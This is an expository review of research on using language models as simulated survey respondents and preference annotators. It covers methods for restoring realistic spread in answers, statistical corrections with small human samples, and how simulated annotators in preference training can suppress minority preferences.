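*Deep Binding* (Kang et al.) extended this to an interview of up to ten open-ended questions, such as those used in oral history projects. The base model writes each answer with its earlier ones in context. A second model rejects answers that contradict the story or contain stray text such as computer code. This produced about 41,000 stories, averaging around 2,500 tokens each.

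As described earlier, these stories brought simulated partisan hostility closer to its real level. The published figures can also be used to calculate the spread within the parties. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' means divided by their pooled standard deviation, so dividing the difference by d gives that standard deviation. The table shows the results for ratings of the Democratic Party's morality, intelligence and similar traits.

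| Respondents | Gap between the parties | SD within parties |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1.63 | 0.74 |
| Base models, list of demographic answers | 0.05–0.69 | 0.94–1.11 |
| Base models, Anthology | 0.38–1.00 | 0.83–1.20 |
| Base models, interviews | 0.70–1.26 | 0.70–1.02 |
| GPT-4o, analysis of a life story | 1.26 | 0.35 |

When given only a list of demographic facts, the base models simulated partisans who disagreed too much within each party and too little between parties, the opposite of the usual problem. The interviews widened the gap between parties. They also brought the spread within parties close to the human level for two of the five models, Qwen2 72B and Qwen2.5 72B, but the other three remained too varied.

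GPT-4o came as close to the real gap as the best base model, but its variance within parties was only about 22% of the human variance. It used a method called Generative Agent, which has the model analyze the story as experts such as a psychologist might, then predict the person's most likely answer. Asking for the most likely answer removes variety, so the low variance may come from the method as well as from GPT-4o's fine-tuning.

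The interviews worked less well when simulated partisans had to guess how the other party sees people. Republicans in the original study misjudged Democrats' ratings by 1.18 points on average. With interviews, the simulated figure was 1.06 for Qwen2.5 72B but 2.72 for Qwen2 72B. Consistency seems to matter. In a test with Mistral Small, rejecting contradictory answers reduced the Wasserstein distance from the human data by 41% for Democrats and 54% for Republicans.

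Of the methods in this section, the interviews have the most direct evidence of improving the spread of answers within groups, but that evidence comes from base models, which many commercial developers don't offer. Longer descriptions may not help a tuned model in the same way, since adding details to GPT-5-mini's personas mostly made its answers easier to predict from the persona.

### Spread that comes from the scoring

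Semantic similarity rating changes how software scores the answer and leaves the persona unchanged. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025) tested it on 57 surveys about ideas for personal care products, with 9,300 human responses. All the researchers work for PyMC Labs, which publishes the software, or Colgate-Palmolive, which makes such products, so both employers have an interest in the method's success.

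The model sees a product idea and writes a short reply, in a persona, about how likely it is to buy the product. An embedding model then measures how similar the reply is to five reference statements, one for each point on the scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The share of the answer assigned to point r is:

share(r) = (similarity to statement r − lowest similarity) / sum of these differences

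Suppose a reply has similarities of 0.50, 0.54, 0.58, 0.64 and 0.62 to the five statements. Subtracting 0.50 leaves 0, 0.04, 0.08, 0.14 and 0.12, which become shares of 0%, 11%, 21%, 37% and 32%. Ratings distributed this way have a standard deviation of about 1 point. The survey would therefore appear to show a good deal of disagreement even if every simulated customer wrote the same reply.

Semantic similarity rating improved the match with human ratings. Maier and colleagues scored the match as 1 minus the largest gap between the cumulative human and simulated shares, so a perfect match scores 1. GPT-4o scored 0.26 when it chose a number directly, 0.72 when a second call converted its written reply into a number, and 0.88 with semantic similarity rating. Part of this gain came from a more accurate average. GPT-4o's ratings averaged 2.96 when it chose a number directly and 3.77 with semantic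 similarity rating, compared with 4.0 for people.

The researchers adjusted the reference statements by hand to suit the same 57 surveys, so these scores don't show how well the method would work on new products. They also used human data in the process, though they didn't train the model on it.

A further experiment shows how little the match reveals about differences between people. When Maier and colleagues removed all demographic facts from Gemini 2.0 Flash's prompts, its best score for matching the human distribution rose from 0.82 to 0.91. But the model became much worse at telling popular products from unpopular ones, and the correlation fell from 92% to 50% of the highest value that the noise in the human data allows.

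With personas, semantic similarity rating also exaggerated differences between products. The standard deviation of the products' average ratings was about 0.3 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for people. The method can restore the total spread of answers about a typical product, but there is no evidence that it restores real disagreement within groups.

### Generating more varied personas

Researchers can also ask a model to invent the respondents. If one prompt requests a whole batch, they may all be variations on a few familiar types. According to *Consistently Wrong* (2026), on the research blog CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr compared this batch method with two others. One builds up respondents step by step. The other first creates a diverse set of personas, then expands it into a larger sample.

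They ran a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, using ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini alongside three samples of real people. The two-stage method made the results much more repeatable. It passed 86% of consistency checks on average, compared with 75% for the step-by-step method, 59% for the batch method and 87% for people. Agreement with the human answers improved much less, averaging below 0.50 on a scale up to 1 in nearly all simulations.

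The summary includes no separate figures for spread, so it is unknown how more diverse personas affect disagreement within groups. Repeatability doesn't measure spread, because a simulation in which all the simulated people gave one identical answer every week would be perfectly repeatable with no spread at all.

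## Can human data correct a simulated population?

Changing the prompt adds no information about how real people answer. A researcher who has collected some real answers can use them to train the model or to correct the figures calculated from its output.

### Training on the share who give each answer

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, gave models a question and a group, such as people living in the American South, and recorded the probability the model assigned to each answer letter. Training then reduced the KL divergence between these probabilities and the shares of the group that actually chose each answer, averaged over all questions and groups. As in ordinary text prediction, this loss is lowest when the two match, and it heavily penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to an answer that a minority chose.

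The training data, SubPOP, cover 3,229 Pew questions and 22 American groups. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from human answers on about 500 other Pew questions.

| Source of the predictions | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base model | 0.173 | 0.106 |
| Llama 2 7B, chat model | 0.308 | 0.109 |
| Llama 3 70B, base model | 0.138 | 0.094 |
| Equal shares for every answer | 0.178 | – |
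| Random resample of the real respondents | 0.031 | – |

The paper reports a 32% to 46% improvement over the best prompts, although its published distances imply 32% to 40% on these questions. Before training, the chat model did far worse than giving every answer an equal share, because it put most of its probability on one answer letter. Training nearly closed its gap with the base model, so most of the variety lost in post-training was recoverable here. On questions from the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs, the chat model stayed further behind the base model (0.148 against 0.121).

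Even the best model was about three times as far from the human answers as the resample was. More training data would help, but with diminishing returns. A quarter of the data produced about three quarters of the improvement, and Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data would reduce Mistral 7B's distance from the human answers only from 0.096 to 0.07.

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, used the same kind of loss on country-level results from the World Values Survey. They scored each prediction as 1 minus its Jensen–Shannon divergence from the human answers, so a perfect match scores 1. Training raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's score from about 0.65 to 0.89 for countries left out of training, but from 0.59 to only 0.78 for questions left out. This is a serious limitation, because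 researchers most need simulations for questions that nobody has asked yet.

Much of what the models learned was how people in general answer surveys, rather than how particular countries answer them. Training raised Llama's average score over all the tests from 0.613 to 0.823, but the trained model still scored 0.786 when the prompt named a random wrong country, so more than four fifths of the gain didn't depend on naming the right one. The answers of all seven models also varied less between countries than people's answers do, with or without training. Training on distributions can thus restore disagreement within a country while leaving countries too similar to each other.

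### Why training on single answers can widen or narrow the spread

Many surveys have too few respondents to reliably estimate what share of each group gives each answer, so researchers often train models on individual answers. Ziaei did this in the experiments described earlier, and the models became more accurate but less varied. Other researchers have trained on individual answers and increased the variety. Whether variety falls or rises depends largely on what the training rewards and how the researcher reads the model's output.

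Suppose 60% of a group agree and 40% disagree. The table shows the best possible model under five kinds of training, assuming a neutral starting model for the fourth.

| What the model trains on | Probability of "agree" |
|---|---|
| The shares, 60% and 40%, with the KL loss | 60% |
| One hundred people's answers, with cross-entropy | 60% |
| The majority answer only, with cross-entropy | 100% |
| Pairs of a real answer and a different one, with DPO at β = 0.05 | over 99.9% |
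| A reward for matching a random person's answer | 100% |

The first two rows agree because cross-entropy and the KL loss differ only by a constant. Training on each single answer raises the probability the model gives that answer, and these effects balance when the model's probabilities match the true shares. In the last three rows, the minority answers are missing or the majority outweighs them.

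Suh and colleagues compared the first three methods directly. Llama 2 7B's distance from the human answers was 0.106 after training on the share of people who gave each answer, and 0.107 after training on data in which each answer appeared as often as people gave it. Training on only the most common answer left the distance at 0.163, barely better than no training.

How researchers read the output also matters. At temperature 0, which Ziaei's main tests used, all five models in the table would answer "agree" every time.

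Correction also requires enough individual answers. Skobelev and colleagues trained four models on survey answers and measured their collision probability, the chance that two answers match. The models needed about 3,000 examples before their median stayed within 10% of the human level on all three surveys. Training on fewer examples could make answers more uniform. Qwen3.5 2B started close to the human level, but early in training its answers to the General Social Survey matched 2.22 times as often as people's did.

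Matching the human collision probability doesn't guarantee the right answers. Two randomly chosen answers have a 52% chance of matching in both a 60–40 split and a 40–60 split, so a model could reverse the majority and still score perfectly on this measure.

### A test on questions nobody had answered yet

A model may have seen published survey results in its training data, which would make a simulation look better than it is. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) ruled this out in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* by registering their predictions before the survey took place. They built personas from 1,271 respondents to the 2025 Baltimore Area Survey, giving GPT-4.1 each person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions. The model then answered 22 questions planned for the 2026 survey, which 1,161 people later completed.

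The researchers also tested two versions of GPT-4.1, each fine-tuned on only 85 people's answers from earlier waves of the survey. They put all answers on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged the variance over the 22 questions.

| | Mean variance | Correlation with the human ranking of questions by variance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no survey training | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Fine-tuned on 2025 answers | 0.09 | 0.44 |
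| Fine-tuned on 2024 answers | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| People | 0.10 | 0.92 (between two halves of the sample) |

Fine-tuning brought the average variance most of the way to the human level, but it was much less successful at reproducing which questions divide people. After fine-tuning, a statistical test still found differences between the full distributions of simulated and human answers on 21 or 22 of the 22 questions, compared with 20 before. For the number of neighbours people know by name, fine-tuning moved the distribution further from the human one.

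A model can match the variance of human answers and still predict the wrong majority. On one question, the untrained model predicted that 64% of residents had opened a window in the past 24 hours, while the real figure was 37.5%. The variance, p(1 − p), was 0.23 in both cases.

Researchers choosing questions for a survey may need only a rough ranking. GPT-4.1's average answers had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the human averages, and fine-tuning didn't improve this. The simulation was also good at predicting which questions would separate city from county residents (0.88). It could not predict which would separate conservatives from liberals (0.08), though the real differences were so small that two halves of the human sample agreed only weakly on them (0.35).

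### Correcting the estimate and leaving the model alone

The second approach treats the simulation as a cheap but unreliable measuring instrument. A researcher simulates a large population, asks a small random sample of real people the same question, and simulates those same people too. The prediction-powered estimate of the population's average is:

estimate = simulated mean + average of (human answer − simulated answer)

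The first term covers the large population, and the second covers the small matched sample. If the simulation is 10 points too high on average, the second term will be about −10 and cancel the error. The estimate is therefore unbiased no matter how poor the simulation is, provided the real people are a random sample of the population.

Removing the bias doesn't make the estimate precise. If the simulated population is very large, nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the second term:

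standard error = √[(σ_h² + σ_s² − 2ρσ_hσ_s) / n]

Here σ_h and σ_s are the standard deviations of the human and simulated answers, ρ is the correlation between each person's real and simulated answers, and n is the number of real people. Suppose the answers of 100 people have an SD of 20, the simulated answers have an SD of 5, and the correlation is 0.25. The sum in parentheses is 400 + 25 − 50 = 375, so the standard error is √3.75, or about 1.94. The 100 people alone would give 20/√100 = 2.00, so adding a million simulated respondents reduces the standard error about as much as adding seven real people would.

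It might seem that a simulation with more realistic spread would do better. In fact, if the simulated SD were 20 and the correlation stayed at 0.25, the standard error would rise to 2.45, worse than using no simulation at all. Researchers can prevent this by multiplying every simulated answer in the formula by a weight λ. The best weight for a very large simulated population is ρσ_h/σ_s, which reduces the standard error to:

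σ_h × √(1 − ρ²) / √n

The simulated SD no longer appears, so only the correlation matters. In the first example, the best weight was already 1. The compressed simulation adds little because it contains little information about which people differ from the average, and stretching its answers would not add any.

| Correlation between real and simulated answers | Standard error with 100 people | Equivalent number of real people |
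|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.94 | 107 |
| 0.50 | 1.73 | 133 |
| 0.70 | 1.43 | 196 |
| 0.90 | 0.87 | 526 |

The digital twins, each built from more than 500 of a person's answers, had an average correlation of about 0.2 with the people they copied. At that correlation, adding twins' answers to a survey of 100 people would make its estimates about as precise as those from a survey of 104 people.

The method can also estimate the size of a minority, by scoring the minority answer as 1 and every other answer as 0. But if the simulation never produces the minority answer, every simulated score is 0 and the formula reduces to the share in the human sample. The simulation then adds nothing to the estimate, and its lack of variety is most damaging for estimates of this kind.

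### What 100 real answers can fix

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested the method on a national diet survey and two Pew questions, one about living standards and one about the Supreme Court. They simulated answers in four ways, two with prompting and two with fine-tuning. Without correction, the average error of the four simulation methods was between 35% and 86% of the true value. The worst single result came from a model trained on SubPOP's multiple-choice opinion questions, which missed the average daily calorie intake by 181%.

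With 100 human answers and the best weight λ on the simulation, the average error fell to between 2.8% and 5.4%. This drop was mostly due to the human answers, because a plain average of 100 randomly chosen people would also have no systematic bias. The best λ averaged 0.15, 0.3 and 0.05 on the three questions, so the formula gave the simulation little weight. Adding the simulation improved precision as much as collecting 1% to 14% more human data would have, depending on the question and the method. When Krsteski and colleagues fixed λ at 1, the simulation made the estimates less precise than the human answers alone.

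A researcher with a limited budget has to decide how many human answers to use for fine-tuning and how many for correction. The same people can't be used for both, because a model's errors on its own training examples are misleadingly small. With 1,000 answers from the diet survey, error was lowest when 20% went to fine-tuning and 80% to correction. Using more for fine-tuning gave slightly more precision but larger and less predictable errors. Krsteski and colleagues therefore advise keeping most of the answers for correction. If the goal is instead a better simulation for follow-up questions, they advise using all of the answers for fine-tuning.

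Correction changes the final estimate but not the simulated answers. In the two-group example at the start, the real means were 40 and 60 and the simulated ones 30 and 70. The average difference between real and simulated answers is zero, so the correction would leave the overall mean at 50 and the gap between the groups at twice its real size. Krsteski and colleagues had a similar problem in the diet survey, where they applied one correction to everyone. Error fell in six of the seven subgroups they report but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. Reliable subgroup estimates need a human sample from each subgroup, which cancels much of the saving from simulation.

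### Correcting individual answers

Some methods try to correct each simulated answer. Jiang and Liu (2026), in *LLM human response alignment via multi-sample debiasing*, ask the model the same question several times per persona and train a separate small network to predict the real person's answer from all the responses. Earlier corrections typically used one simulated answer, which can't show whether the model was nearly certain or undecided. In an artificial test with eight repeats, the average squared error was 0.33 with one answer, 0.15 with the mean of all eight, and 0.08 with all eight supplied separately.

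On real data, the method reduced the error in predicting individuals by 24% and 27% on two surveys and by up to 71% on a school test. Jiang and Liu also found that their corrected answers matched the human distribution better than other corrections did. But repeated answers are useful only if they differ, and GPT-5-mini gave the same answer about 70% of the time in the European data. The training also minimizes squared error, so its ideal output is the average answer of everyone with the same description and simulated answers. Like any other predictor's, the answers from even a perfect version of the method would therefore vary less than real people's.

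### Why the right total variance can put the disagreement in the wrong place

A researcher who knows the human variance could stretch the simulated answers around their mean, or add random noise, until the total variances match. The table applies both fixes to the two-group example.

| | People | Simulation | Stretched | Noise added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group means | 40 and 60 | 30 and 70 | 28 and 72 | 30 and 70 |
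| SD within each group | 20 | 5 | 5.4 | 10 |
| Total variance | 500 | 425 | 500 | 500 |

Both corrected versions have exactly the right total variance, but neither comes close to the real amount of disagreement within the groups. Stretching widens the already exaggerated gap between the groups, and adding noise leaves that gap unchanged.

With enough human data, a researcher could correct each group separately, moving the means to 40 and 60 and stretching the answers within each group fourfold. Every figure in the table would then match, but the wrong personas could still be the dissenters, because stretching a group's answers doesn't change their order or their correlation with real people's answers. In the Lithuanian audit, for example, stretching would turn the personas who found recent changes irrelevant into even stronger opponents of change without making them more like the real opponents.

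Noise has the opposite fault because it assigns dissent at random. If the real dissenters in a group are mostly renters and the persona doesn't mention housing, noise will produce dissent at the same rate among homeowners and renters.

Adding noise works in one special case, when the simulation gives the correct average for every persona. Noise with the variance that the personas leave unexplained then produces a faithful sample of answers to a single question. In the example with 100 people, the simulated SD of 5 is what a perfect predictor with a correlation of 0.25 would have, and noise with a variance of 375 would raise it to 20. Actual models don't meet this condition, since their answers often depend on the persona too much or in the wrong way. Even with a perfect predictor, adding separate noise to each answer would weaken the correlations between a person's answers to different questions.

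### Simulating a whole set of answers

To keep these links, *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (Huang, Li and Shao, 2026) generates complete questionnaires. One model learns from real data how often people give each answer. A second learns from complete questionnaires to answer each question based on a person's earlier answers, with the questions in random order. The researchers generate 16 candidate questionnaires per respondent and pool them within each population group. Without editing individual answers, they then adjust how often each questionnaire enters the final sample until the share of each answer matches the first model's prediction.

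This invented example has two yes-or-no questions, about being satisfied with life and being happy.

| | Yes to both | Yes to one | No to both | Yes to each question | Cronbach's α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 10% | 35% | 60% | 0.88 |
| Questions simulated separately | 36% | 48% | 16% | 60% | 0 |
| Questions simulated in sequence | 70% | 10% | 20% | 75% | 0.85 |
| Sequence after reweighting | 54% | 12% | 34% | 60% | 0.86 |

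Cronbach's α measures how consistently people answer a set of r related questions:

α = r/(r − 1) × (1 − sum of the questions' variances / variance of the total score)

Simulating each question separately gets the distribution of answers to each one exactly right, but it produces many people who are satisfied yet unhappy, or dissatisfied yet happy. The total score then has a variance of 0.48 instead of 0.86, because a person's high and low answers tend to cancel out. A score that combines several questions can therefore lose variance even if every question has the right spread.

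Huang and colleagues tested the method on a 21-question scale of personal values from the European Social Survey and a 12-question scale for teachers. The table shows Qwen3.5 9B's errors on the values scale in countries left out of training. The last two columns are Jensen–Shannon divergences from the human data.

| Method | Error in α | Error in single answers | Error in combinations of answers |
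|---|---|---|---|
| No survey training | 0.625 | 0.084 | 0.175 |
| Trained on separate questions | 0.493 | 0.014 | 0.039 |
| Trained on questions in sequence | 0.089 | 0.045 | 0.049 |
| Complete questionnaires, reweighted | 0.028 | 0.014 | 0.009 |

The reweighted questionnaires had the smallest errors in α and in combinations of answers in all 12 comparisons across the two surveys. The advantage was smaller when both the questions and the countries were new. The error in combinations was then 0.045, compared with 0.061 for separate training. The method can also work with less data. After training on 1,000 people instead of 28,268, the error in α was 0.066 on questions left out of training, compared with 0.406 for separate training.

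The tests covered combinations of answers within sets of closely related questions, where answers tend to go together. They don't show whether the method produces people whose views cut across the usual political camps, a group that simulations often lack. Reweighting can make rare questionnaires more common, but it can't add a combination of opinions that the second model never generates.

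## What happens to minority preferences when simulated annotators supply the training data?

Developers also use simulated judgments to train other models. A simulated annotator is a language model that judges replies in place of a person, usually by reading two replies to the same prompt and choosing the better one. If simulated annotators rarely choose the replies a minority of people would prefer, a model trained on their choices has little chance to learn what that minority likes.

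### From simulated votes to a new model

Preference fine-tuning begins with annotators ranking possible outputs. As *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes, the developer may combine their rankings, for instance by majority rule, before training a reward model on them. The developer can replace the human annotators with simulated ones without changing the rest of the training, whether it uses RLHF or DPO.

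*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) traces the use of simulated annotators to Bai and colleagues (2022), who trained an assistant on human judgments of helpfulness and a language model's judgments of harmlessness. Simulated annotators are attractive mainly because they are cheaper. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) lists sixteen models and tools that labelled its preference data, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3. They followed nearly the same guidelines as the human annotators, and their prompts included up to eight labelled examples and a note on how controversial the task was.

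In this invented example, 70% of people prefer a short reply to a question and 30% prefer a long one, while simulated annotators choose the short reply 95% of the time. The reference model gives both replies equal probability, and β is 0.5. Under the earlier formula for the best possible model, training raises the odds in the votes to the power 1/β, so here it squares them.

| | Human votes | Simulated votes |
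|---|---|---|
| Votes for the short reply | 70% | 95% |
| Odds in the votes | 2.33 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| Difference in reward | 0.85 | 2.94 |
| Odds in the trained model | 5.44 to 1 | 361 to 1 |
| Trained model gives the short reply | 84.5% | 99.7% |

The model trained on human votes gives the long reply about one time in six, and the model trained on simulated votes gives it one time in 362.

The share of the loss caused by simulated annotators depends on β. At β = 0.1, human votes alone would reduce the long reply to about one in 4,800 outputs, so few users would notice a further loss from simulated votes. At that setting, simulated votes matter more when people are more evenly split. If people split 55 to 45 and simulated annotators split 80 to 20, the majority reply would make up 88% of outputs with human votes and more than 99.99% with simulated ones.

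### Disagreement at the right rate, about the wrong things

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built a cheap simulator for research on preference fine-tuning. GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with human annotators 65% of the time, almost as often as the annotators agreed with each other (66%). But GPT-4 was far too consistent, as measured by how often one judgment differed from the majority of three others from the same source.

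| Source of the judgments | Differed from the majority |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 35% |
| GPT-4 with one prompt | 10% |
| Pool of 13 simulated annotators | 26% |
| The same pool, with 25% of judgments flipped | 43% |

The 13 simulated annotators combined different OpenAI models with different prompts. For training, the researchers also reversed a quarter of the pool's judgments at random to reproduce over-optimization, in which a model's score from the reward model keeps rising while people start to like its answers less. Over-optimization appeared in training with human judgments and with the noisy pool, but not with a single GPT-4 prompt. The simulator ranked training methods almost exactly as human judgments did, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

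The flips reproduce a rate of disagreement, but not who disagrees or about what. Flipping a quarter of the votes turns a share p into 0.25 + 0.5p, whatever the replies contain. In these invented examples, that gives very different pairs nearly the same split:

| Pair of replies | People | Simulated annotators | After 25% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct answer and a wrong one | 98–2 | 99–1 | 74.5–25.5 |
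| A short answer and a long one | 70–30 | 95–5 | 72.5–27.5 |
| Two equally popular jokes | 50–50 | 95–5 | 72.5–27.5 |

The flips happen to repair the second pair, but they also create many false votes for a wrong answer and leave the vote between the two jokes far from even. Because each flip is independent, the simulated dissent contains no consistent group of people who like long answers.

The noise made the trained model worse. Dubois and colleagues asked people to compare trained models with Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. People preferred the model trained on human judgments 55% of the time, the one trained with the single GPT-4 prompt 50% and the one trained with the noisy pool 43%, compared with 44% for the starting model. Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend a single consistent annotator for training models that people will use, which gives developers a reason to choose the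 least varied source of judgments.

Even the human judgments in this study left out some dissent, because the researchers kept only the 16 of 34 crowdworkers who agreed with the researchers' own choices more than 70% of the time. This filter removes careless workers, but it can also remove careful ones with unusual preferences.

### Why people choose different replies

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that dissent among annotators is mostly not carelessness. If that is right, losing it could do harm. The paper studies two collections of human judgments: MultiPref, with four annotators per pair of replies, and HelpSteer2, with three to five. Annotators disagreed about which reply was better in about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, leaving out cases where nobody had more than a slight preference. Three of the researchers classified the causes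 of 50 disagreements from each collection. A disagreement could have several causes, and the table shows the most common ones.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
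| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that individual preferences explain most disagreements, but they looked for causes after learning that people had disagreed. Almost any two replies differ in length or format, so finding such a difference doesn't prove that it caused the disagreement.

Asking the same people twice is a better test. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a study in which annotators contradicted themselves about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If each annotator has a fixed preference but sometimes records the wrong one at random, that rate means about 15% of judgments are wrong. An observed 70–30 split would then come from a true split of about 78–22. Correcting for the errors would shrink the minority by about a quarter, so most of it would be real.

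Developers often discard this information even when people supply the judgments. Zhang and colleagues describe keeping only the majority vote as standard practice. Suppose people prefer one kind of reply to another by 70–30, and five of them vote on each of many such pairs. The more popular kind wins the majority vote in 84% of pairs. Training on those majority votes at β = 0.5 would produce that kind of reply 96% of the time, compared with 84.5% when training on the individual votes.

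A reward model trained on such combined labels scored the two replies in a pair almost as far apart when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. On HelpSteer2, the average gap was 1.34 when annotators strongly preferred opposite replies and 1.57 when they agreed.

### Can a model tell when people disagree?

A simulated annotator could avoid overruling minorities by declaring a tie when people disagree about which of two replies is better. Zhang and colleagues tested a widely used prompt that asks a language model to judge two replies. On the MultiPref dataset, the model picked a winner in 73% of the pairs that people agreed on and 76% of the pairs that they disagreed on most.

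Its choices on divisive pairs also favored particular kinds of reply. When people disagreed about whether a model should comply with a risky request or refuse it, it picked the reply that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Such errors don't cancel out over many pairs, as random ones would. A model trained on these judgments would learn to comply even where many people want a refusal.

Models do somewhat better when the prompt asks them what share of people would give each label. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this on hate speech, emotions in online comments and the HelpSteer2 replies. They compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 series, whose training rewards answers that a program can check. The table shows the correlation between the predicted and real variance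 of the labels, averaged over models of five sizes.

| Source of the prediction | Hate speech | Chatbot replies |
|---|---|---|
| Chat models, immediate answer | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Chat models, step-by-step reasoning | 0.36 | 0.18 |
| Reasoning models | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| DeBERTa, trained on human labels | 0.55 | 0.02 |

The researchers trained DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, on thousands of labelled examples. It failed on chatbot replies, which suggests that disagreement about these replies is either noisier than disagreement about hate speech or depends on tastes that the text doesn't reveal.

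The researchers also selected items on which the smaller side made up between a third and a half of the annotators. A constant guess of 50% would be off by at most 17 percentage points on any of these items. On the pairs of chatbot replies, the language models were off by 20 to 27 points on average, so their estimates did not reflect how closely the annotators were split.

Reasoning models did worse than matching chat models in 82% of comparisons on these divisive items, and making them reason for longer rarely helped. But chat models usually improved when they reasoned step by step, so reasoning itself may not be the problem. In the 40 cases Ni and colleagues read, the reasoning models mostly assumed everyone would apply the guidelines in the same way, while the chat models considered people's different backgrounds. Training on problems with one correct answer may encourage that assumption.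 Larger models predicted the majority's label better, but improved less on the divisive items.

More recent models also have trouble predicting individual judgments. In *How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2026) used 321 Japanese high-school students' ratings of feedback on their biology answers. GPT-5's average ratings for different kinds of feedback had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the students' averages. For individual ratings, the six models tested often reached only about 0.1, even when given the student's personality profile. Adding six of the student's other ratings improved every model's predictions, and Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 0.48.

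A panel of different models can show where human annotators disagree better than any single model can. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models classify texts from 14 political science studies, using the same written rules as three human coders. The models disagreed with each other most on the texts that also divided the coders. Apart from one older model, they agreed with the coders about as often as the coders agreed with each other.

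This is good evidence that several models together can find ambiguous texts, but it may not apply to preferences. The human coders were the three researchers, all doctoral students at Harvard, and they followed rules for classifying each text regardless of their own opinion of it. Their disagreements therefore came mainly from unclear texts or rules. With preferences, two people can fully understand a pair of replies and still prefer different ones. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites a wider comparison in which the spread of models' labels only partly matched human disagreement and depended on the model.

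### What researchers have seen in trained models

*Under the Surface* (Das, de Langis and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that training can increase the loss of minority preferences. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and three other models to label texts as varied crowdworkers might, on subjects such as offensiveness, hate speech and moral rules. They ran each model at five sampling settings to imitate different people. GPT-3.5 matched the majority's label most often and minority labels least often.

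GPT-3.5 sometimes gave the same label every time to text that divided people, and that label did not always match the majority's. When it didn't, the simulated annotator replaced the majority's view as well as the minority's. For example, four people rated the sentiment of a tweet about an old dog needing to learn new tricks as 2, 3, 2 and 3, while GPT-3.5 rated it 1 all five times.

Das and colleagues then trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to predict the simulated labels. Its predictions were even more concentrated on the common answers than the simulated labels were, and sometimes left out a minority opinion entirely.

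They also trained RoBERTa reward models on human or simulated preferences and tested how often each predicted what people preferred. The task in one dataset was to pick the more positive or negative of two sentences, and in the other it was to pick the better of two answers to a question.

| Training data | Sentiment | Answers to questions |
|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | 49% | 80% |
| Simulated preferences | 34% | 69% |

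On the sentiment task, GPT-3 relied on single emotional words more than people did, which may explain part of the loss. These reward models learned human preferences less well from simulated data, but the scores don't show whether the extra errors fell mainly on minority preferences.

*Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) found a similar loss for rare categories, on which both the language model and the classifier trained on its labels did poorly. On one set of product descriptions, accuracy fell from 96% with human labels to 66% with labels from a small model. But a rare category is different from a minority opinion, because annotators may agree completely about which products belong to it.

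None of these studies measured how often a chat model gives minority-preferred replies after training on simulated judgments. In the invented example, the short reply rises from 84.5% to 99.7% of outputs and the long reply becomes about 56 times rarer, but these figures are inferred from the formula.

### The case that no group loses out

*Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (Brown, Atreja and colleagues, 2025) reached a much more reassuring conclusion. The researchers used four sets of human labels (two on toxic comments, one on offensive comments and one on polite emails). They had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash label the same texts with three prompts, producing about 75,000 labels. They then tested whether the models agreed more often with men than with other annotators, with white than with non-white annotators, and with college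 graduates than with people without a degree.

The differences between groups were small, with estimated probabilities of agreement all between 0.46 and 0.55, and the models did not consistently favor any group. They agreed more with white annotators about offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-white annotators about toxicity in one dataset. Within each dataset, the three models generally agreed more with the same groups, which suggests that the texts or the annotators mattered more than a bias in any one model.

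By far the best predictor of agreement was how much people disagreed about the text. The choice of model and prompt also mattered, but less consistently. Leaving human disagreement out of the analysis hardly changed the demographic results, so the disagreement was not hiding a group difference. Brown and colleagues conclude that researchers can use simulated labels without substantial representational harm. They also advise against adding demographic personas, because the possible gain is small and they can introduce stereotypes.

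*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports that its simulated ratings were generally no less accurate for minority demographic groups, with a few exceptions, but were poor on conversation tasks where people often disagreed.

These results fit the weak effects of identity on annotation tasks described earlier, but they do not rule out a large loss of minority opinions. Suppose two demographic groups both split 70–30 between a short and a long reply, and a simulated annotator always chooses the short one. The annotator agrees with 70% of each group, so comparing the groups shows no bias, even though it never chooses the reply that the other 30% of each group prefer.

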